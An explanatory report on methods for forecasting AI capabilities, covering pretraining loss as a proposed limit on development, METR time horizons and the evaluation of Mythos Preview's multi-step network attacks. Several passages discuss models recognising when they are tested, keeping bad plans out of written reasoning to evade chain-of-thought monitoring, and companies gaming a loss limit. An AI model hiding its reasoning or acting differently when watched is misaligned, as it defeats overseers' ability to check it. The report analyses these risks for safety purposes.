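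That information doesn't remove the problem with S-curves. A proxy metric can improve steadily while every model is at chance, but the developer still needs to know how far it must improve before accuracy rises. The ten benchmark forecasts relied on accuracy scores at earlier checkpoints for this. If those scores had been flat, many different curves would have fitted them.

A related method uses a model's internal state instead of its predictions. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained small networks (probes) to estimate whether a model would solve a given problem. Given one problem that the model tends to solve and one that it doesn't, their best probe ranked the two correctly about 79% of the time, against 58% for a method based on loss. Probing also cut testing time from about an hour to three minutes. The probes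 still worked on later checkpoints of the same run. But they are trained on the model's own successes and failures, so they are mainly a faster way to test an ability the model already has.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used this correlation to make forecasts from the scores of many public models, so a forecaster doesn't have to train new ones. Their method summarizes the scores with a few shared ability factors, then relates those factors to compute and to performance on the target task. But Patel and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind need a broad set of models with nontrivial scores. If every public model performs at chance on a task, the scores don't vary with ability, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

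Truong and colleagues use a more detailed version of this idea, taken from the design of school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

chance of a right answer = S(d × (ability − difficulty))

ability = a × log(C) + b

S is the same S-shaped function as before, and d measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose d is 1, a question's difficulty is 2, and ability grows by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. A model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly. With 100 times the compute, the chance is 50%, and with 10,000 times, it is 88%. Once the researchers know the difficulties, they need only a few well-chosen questions to estimate a new model's ability. They use the probability each model gives to the right option, which carries more information than whether the model answered correctly.

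The researchers tested the method on models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on one of 25 datasets. They estimated the difficulty of each question from models trained on five of the datasets, then forecast which of the other 20 would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. They used 500 of the 37,682 available questions, 50 from each of ten benchmarks.

The method's rankings were about as good as those from a conventional fit to the right answer's probability on ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, and better on four other benchmarks. The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues think this is because nearly all the questions in those three benchmarks are equally difficult, so each question reveals little about a model's ability.

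The approach mainly reduces testing, because the small models have to answer fewer questions. A developer still has to train those models, although Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) says the approach greatly reduces the demands of training.

The method can also predict scores on hard questions from answers to easy ones. In one example, abilities estimated on ARC Easy gave a good forecast of how scores on ARC Challenge would rise. The forecast relied on knowing how difficult the ARC Challenge questions were, which the researchers had estimated from other models' answers. Truong and colleagues say this requirement limits the method to established benchmarks. The method can't be used to predict a new ability, because a question on which no model has done better than chance could be just above the best model's ability or far beyond it.

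### Forecasting an ability that no smaller model shows

The table compares the methods that these studies tested for how far ahead they can forecast. Forecasting within one training run is easier than forecasting a new model, and the errors measure different quantities.

| Method | Longest lead in compute | Error | Can it work if every smaller model is at chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power law for programming | 1,000 times | No figure published | No, each problem needs some successes |
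| Repeated sampling | 2.6 times | 0.05% to 19% of the score | Yes, if successes are rare but not absent and guessing fails |
| Fine-tuning | 4.3 times | Up to 0.1 in loss | Yes |
| Direct fit to pass rates | About 100 times | About 10% of −log(pass rate) | No, it needs some successes |
| Neural network | 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points | Unlikely, since it relies mainly on past scores |
| Proxy metrics | 18 times, within one run | 2.4 points | It can track progress but not locate the rise |

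The methods that forecast furthest ahead predict further improvement on tasks that small models can already do sometimes. Fine-tuning is the only method with good evidence that it can predict when scores on an ordinary test will rise above chance. At best, it forecast this 4.3 times ahead in compute, which would have covered only part of the eightfold increase from GPT-3 to the largest PaLM model.

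A small model that seems unable to do a task may succeed occasionally over many attempts, and a developer can track that very low success rate as models grow. But if the smallest models fail in all 100,000 attempts, the developer would need larger models or many more attempts. Where improvement speeds up with size, a forecast based on a few rare successes can be much too low.

Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, often at least a few hundred. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a developer might have to create those examples and then train models to be better at it. Both methods also need someone to choose the task in advance and write a test for it.

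## Does pretraining loss still track ability in today's leading models?

All of these forecasting methods need a test for the ability in question, but pretraining loss can be measured without one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use loss to track progress toward abilities that perhaps nobody is testing for yet. On November 22, 2026, he published the losses of OpenAI's base models and proposed common limits on development based partly on loss. Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve and examples of models that became much more capable while their loss hardly changed.

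### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The table combines figures from The Rupture Brief and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's reply, and adds the perplexity each loss implies.

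| Base model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Models that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Models for which Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

These differences are small given how much the models' abilities changed. Between the first row and the fourth, the geometric mean of the probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

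Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, so each loss corresponds to a file size. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and 137 kilobytes at 0.76.

The chart shows loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, as in a scaling law. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of each improvement came from more compute and how much from better data or methods.

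### The argument for tracking loss

Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through better prediction. A measure of prediction should therefore track general intelligence no matter how much of the development work AI systems take over.

A benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly every question, but the loss can keep falling. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that the loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as it improved. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the loss still correlates with performance as people perceive it, though neither writer measured that correlation.

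Measuring loss also captures gains in training efficiency, which measuring compute would miss. A commenter from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. If a company learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, it can then train a much better model within the same limit on compute, but not within the same limit on loss.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects that the main ways of checking whether a model behaves as intended will become less reliable, and that models will more often recognize when someone is testing or training them.

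His forecast therefore covers the amount of change but doesn't specify what will change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss axis. People matched the 0.76 to open mathematical problems after models had begun to solve them. A commenter in the forum thread about Schaeffer and colleagues' paper had made a similar complaint, asking forecasters who extrapolate the loss to say at what value a model would gain a particular ability.

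Yudkowsky's objection is strong against using loss to predict specific abilities. Du and colleagues found loss thresholds for a few exam and mathematics benchmarks, but they located each threshold by testing models on both sides of it. The objection is weaker against using loss as a general warning. If large falls in loss have usually brought important new abilities, a developer has reason to test more widely before the next large fall, even without knowing what to look for.

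*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki has named with his own proposal. Pretraining perplexity is hard to compare across companies, it is detached from tests that a developer can act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows what loss even a perfect predictor would have.

A given reduction in loss takes more compute when the loss is closer to its floor. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. As an illustration, the table applies that rate to OpenAI's code with three invented floors. The true rate for this code may be different.

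| Floor | Compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 | Compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 58 times | 41 times |

Better data or methods can replace some of this compute. But a forecast of when a company will reach 0.69 depends heavily on a floor that nobody has published.

### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses for METR. From 2022 to February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

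The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The loss also changed very unevenly over the period that the first line covers. It fell by 0.086 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but, as Mowshowitz points out, differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, had a lower loss than either.

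One explanation, which gw (2026) proposes in the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, in roughly those terms. The company could then have trained several larger models in quick succession with computing power that it had not been using for pretraining. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but considers it the default hypothesis. It doesn't require AI systems to have sped up the research.

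The published numbers fit this account fairly well. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024, the loss fell by almost 0.06 a year. If OpenAI's models reached 0.76 in the second half of 2026, the average drop over the whole period is also about 0.06 a year, so the recent models may only have returned to an earlier path. This comparison depends on starting with GPT-3.5, because there is hardly any early trend if it starts with GPT-4.

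According to Techkoll, METR added a comparison after Anthropic published its losses, which also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference may come from OpenAI's loss having been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. If so, Anthropic would have had less catching up to do.

If OpenAI is catching up, the fall in loss should also slow once the company has used up its backlog of research and computing power. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, the catch-up explanation will look much weaker.

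Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small dataset is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring one, because every model is tested on the same tokens and an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all. It is more of a problem if the passages resemble what recent models were trained on most.

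Ord also objects that the test text is code and that recent models are trained with more focus on code. The comparison of web-trained and code-trained models showed that more code in the training text can lower the loss on code without a similar gain elsewhere. The acceleration could then partly reflect a change in what OpenAI trains its models on. Losses on several other kinds of text would help settle this, but OpenAI's curve covers only its own code.

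### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied for the company. He also led the 2020 study of scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that the loss doesn't capture what happens afterwards, especially in reinforcement learning.

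He compared the loss with a capability index, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own. The table gives figures on Anthropic's index, as reported by oaoage.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
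| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Their base models predict text about as well as GPT-4o's, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. It also scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, whose base model predicts text better. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

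The pretraining loss could not reflect this improvement, because companies measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Measuring it again afterwards would not help, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing good answers rather than for predicting text that others wrote. The model can therefore get much better at solving problems without getting better at prediction.

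Better pretraining, which lowers the loss, still seems to improve ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, even though it doesn't write out long reasoning as o1 and o3 do. Some of that gain may have come from better post-training. These examples also suggest that a change in post-training can matter more than the differences in loss between models of the same period.

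The four OpenAI models also come from the period when the company first used reinforcement learning on a large scale, so a gain of 22 points at the same loss may be unusual. Finding out how much models normally improve without a change in loss requires comparing more models over a longer period.

### How much improvement happens at a fixed loss

Vladimir Ivanov made such a comparison with models whose parameters anyone can download, known as open-weight models. On November 30, 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, reported results for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model himself, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of this form:

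capability index = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant b is negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score. The constant c is the yearly gain in score for models whose base models have the same loss. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained 90% of the variation in the scores.

Over the same period, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year. If the loss had stayed the same, they would still have gained about 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of that pace (with an interval of 35% to 75%).

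The result also bears on Ord's objection about code. Ivanov measured the loss on three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three correlated strongly, and using one rather than another made little difference to the 52%. He concludes that measuring on code doesn't matter much. He could not test OpenAI's base models, so this is reassuring about open-weight models but doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's dataset.

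The yearly gain of 6.9 points probably comes from more than post-training. It includes the effect of anything that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as the use of longer written reasoning. Better training text may also contribute, since models trained on different texts can have different abilities at the same loss.

Noise in the measured loss could make the estimate too high. If loss is an imperfect measure of how good a base model is, and later base models are usually better, the fit will count some of that improvement as an effect of release date. With only 19 models, a few unusual ones could also shift the result. The estimate changed more when Ivanov restricted the analysis more drastically, for example to one company's models, though 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

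Ivanov is unsure whether the gain of 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss applies to the leading companies' unreleased and closed models. The figure also comes from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. If an agreement stopped them from lowering the loss further, they would probably put more effort into everything else, and the yearly gain could be larger.

### What the loss still tracks

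Improvements in loss and in the capability indexes also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled from April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat in that period. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own index showed a corresponding change in trend.

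The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models caused the 2024 break and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. Each break roughly doubled the company's pace of improvement. The thread asks why reinforcement learning could not explain both, if Anthropic adopted it on a large scale later than OpenAI did. If that is right, a company's index can accelerate because of a change that would not appear in its models' pretraining loss.

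On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, posted a hypothesis about why the 2026 fall in loss did not show up in the indexes. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they predict the next token and how well they use many output tokens to work on a problem, and a benchmark score reflects both. An index could rise steadily if better use of written reasoning drove most of the gains up to 2025 and better prediction drove more of them in 2026. METR labels the post a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

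If the hypothesis is right, the performance of a model that has to answer at once should follow the loss much more closely, because the model can't benefit from using many tokens well. Two sources support this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki, found that a lower base-model loss improves what models can do without writing out their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between loss and this ability, which remained after fine-tuning.

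Pretraining loss still tracks one kind of ability in today's models, which is how much of a problem they can solve without writing out their reasoning. It tracks this imperfectly. The OpenAI researchers found that some changes in network design also improved this ability.

This ability matters for safety because companies watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model that needs less written reasoning leaves less to read. This is one reason Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse as the loss falls.

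### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a first limit, based on the loss and other measurements, and not train models beyond it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to monitoring written reasoning. "We must establish a stopping point," he told *MIT Technology Review*, as The Rupture Brief reports.

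Companies' losses must be on the same scale to be compared with a common limit, but OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code and with their own tokenizers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this is not hard. The companies would still have to agree on a shared test text.

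A company could also raise its model's measured loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A subtler change would be enough. Suppose one kind of token makes up a thousandth of the test text and a model's loss on it is 1. If the developer trains the model to give this token a probability of one in ten billion, the loss on it becomes 23 and the average loss rises by 0.022, which equals a year of OpenAI's progress before 2026. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then have a measured loss of about 0.71 and stay on the permitted side of a limit of 0.70.

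Kaplan raises the same problem. According to oaoage, he says a company can change the loss by how it sets up training or formats the test. The Rupture Brief reports that he thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter this. Davidmanheim considers the loss harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say a concrete number at least leaves less room for manipulation than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

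A limit on pretraining would leave post-training unrestricted. Ivanov calculates that, if his results carry over, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He doesn't count that against the proposal, since halving the speed may be better than no slowdown, or even the right amount. Lorica, describing Anthropic's objections, notes that companies could also keep looking for better training methods while the limit was in place. When it was lifted, they could use all those methods at once, which would produce another delayed catch-up.

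Kaplan's most serious concern is that a limit on loss would push companies to scale up reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is plausible, because reinforcement learning encourages any behavior that earns a high score, whether or not the developer intended it. OpenAI's own study adds some support, finding that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. A model with more control could more easily keep a bad plan out of that reasoning.

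But the same study found that lowering the loss lets models do more without writing anything down. Both routes to a more capable model can therefore make it harder to monitor, and the study doesn't show which harms monitoring more for a given gain in ability. Kaplan prefers to track several things together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a broader set of limits.

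## Have dangerous capabilities been seen coming?

Forecasters have generally been right that AI models would get better at dangerous tasks such as hacking, but often wrong about how soon. The timing is hard to predict partly because many of these tasks take a long series of steps, and most of the harm comes only if someone completes them all.

### Attacks with many steps

To steal a company's data, a hacker may have to get into its network, collect passwords and move between machines. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, a model has the same chance of completing each one, and the attack ends at the first failure.

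| Chance of completing each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 18 | 82% |

The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match scoring of a long answer, but here the all-or-nothing rule comes from the task itself, because a hacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps may gain nothing.

An evaluator who counts completed steps should still get some warning, because the average number of completed steps doubles from 4 to 8 while full success is rare. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts steps in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10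 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The 16 steps were a warning, but they didn't show how close full success was. If all the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 completed none. A model with a one-in-five success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 9% of the time, so some of the later steps are probably much harder than the rest. Success on the easy steps is therefore weak evidence of when a model will get past the hard ones.

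Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, and 3 successes in 10 are compatible with true rates from about 7% to 65%.

Weak elicitation can also hide an ability. The institute let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The evaluators expect it would do better with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could buy. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in the institute's first report. The institute later reported 3 successes in 10 attempts for the version that Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026.

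These tests can exaggerate the danger as well. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How large a jump was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into a single attack.

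Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

There is strong evidence that models' ability to write exploits jumped. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often use a flaw to run arbitrary code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

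Epoch AI drew this line after the model's release, so the model's seven-month lead over it doesn't mean a published forecast was wrong by seven months. The jump would also have been hard to see with the tests available in April, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of them. The gap became clear partly through newer, harder benchmarks, including one in which models must exploit known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine.

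Some evaluators had also tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic released in April was much better. A developer who tests a model partway through training may therefore underestimate the finished one.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

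The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But curl is only one project, and perhaps it had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

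Some security practitioners thought the public reaction was excessive. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said what was known about its use in practice didn't justify the reaction. Forecasting the model's benchmark scores would not have settled that disagreement.

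### What forecasters expected of hacking and biology

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Most of them had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
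|---|---|---|
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters' largest miss was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the score was 35% when the survey began. They correctly expected a large improvement but predicted only a little over half of it. Some judged the benchmark hard and didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because strong hacking results would attract scrutiny.

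Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the level for hacking would rise from low to medium, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did too.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model counted as "high" if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI agrees that it didn't happen, but the forecasters were wrong about the second. Epoch AI adds that another study found the same mistake among biology experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in predicting world events.

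One event that happens after a 30% forecast is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since such events should happen three times in ten. OpenAI also judges the risk level itself, so the answer depended partly on how cautious the company would be.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to forecast in biology than in hacking. A computer can check whether an exploit works, but to measure how much a model helps a beginner in biology, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. These trials are slow, and there is no long series of scores to extrapolate.

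### Time horizons

Another approach is to measure ability at regular intervals and extend the trend over calendar time. The best-known series comes from METR, which describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

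chance of success = S(b × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, S is the S-shaped function used to forecast benchmark scores, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do. The model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

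Estimates of how fast the time horizon grows have risen repeatedly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more long tasks to revise the original estimate of one doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure.

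| Estimate | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first estimate, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Extending the trend of doubling every seven months would have given a prediction of about 7 hours for November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours for public models. The task set had changed in between, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously.

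Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) how quickly her forecast became outdated. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the best earlier model. Cotra then raised her end-of-year forecast to over 100 hours.

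The November figure of 27 hours is within Cotra's original range. If it is comparable, her first forecast was fairly good and the correction went too far. But it may not be, because the newer tasks are harder and she doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure such horizons.

That doubt was reasonable because the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 software tasks in the set took people longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its revised set and estimated the rest. A jump from 5 hours to 12 could therefore be partly noise.

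The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a forum author, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but this would not affect the growth rate because all the horizons would be multiplied by the same number. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the growth rate, and the analysis could not rule this out.

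Also, steady growth in hours may not mean steady growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the faster growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

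### When the trend changes

The trend in general ability changed as well. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. To imitate forecasting, it fitted each curve to the earlier results, tested the curve's predictions on later ones, then added another result and repeated the test.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for models trained to reason in writing and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on this measure, and companies have probably done little reinforcement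 learning for that setting.

A forecaster could have extended the old trend line accurately and still been wrong, because the new line began with a change in how companies trained models. Past scores contained no information about when that change would happen. Even afterwards, several other curves fitted the scores almost as well as the new line, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of improvement.

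METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

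### How forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Benjamin Todd's largest miss in a formal forecast was on FrontierMath. In August 2025, he predicted that the best score at the end of 2026 would be 32%. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. He predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected 3, which models reached in April.

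Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. He had assumed that progress might fall back from the faster trend to the older one, so he often chose a number halfway between them. He also had not realized that, for low scores, going from 2% to 4% can be as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

A better scale helps only if the forecaster knows how fast scores will rise on it. One common scale uses the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, 24% just after, and about 41% a year later. If the odds grow by the same factor the following year, the forecast for the end of 2026 is 96% when that growth is measured from the score before o3, but 60% when it is measured from the score after.

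Forecasts about famous problems in mathematics were much worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

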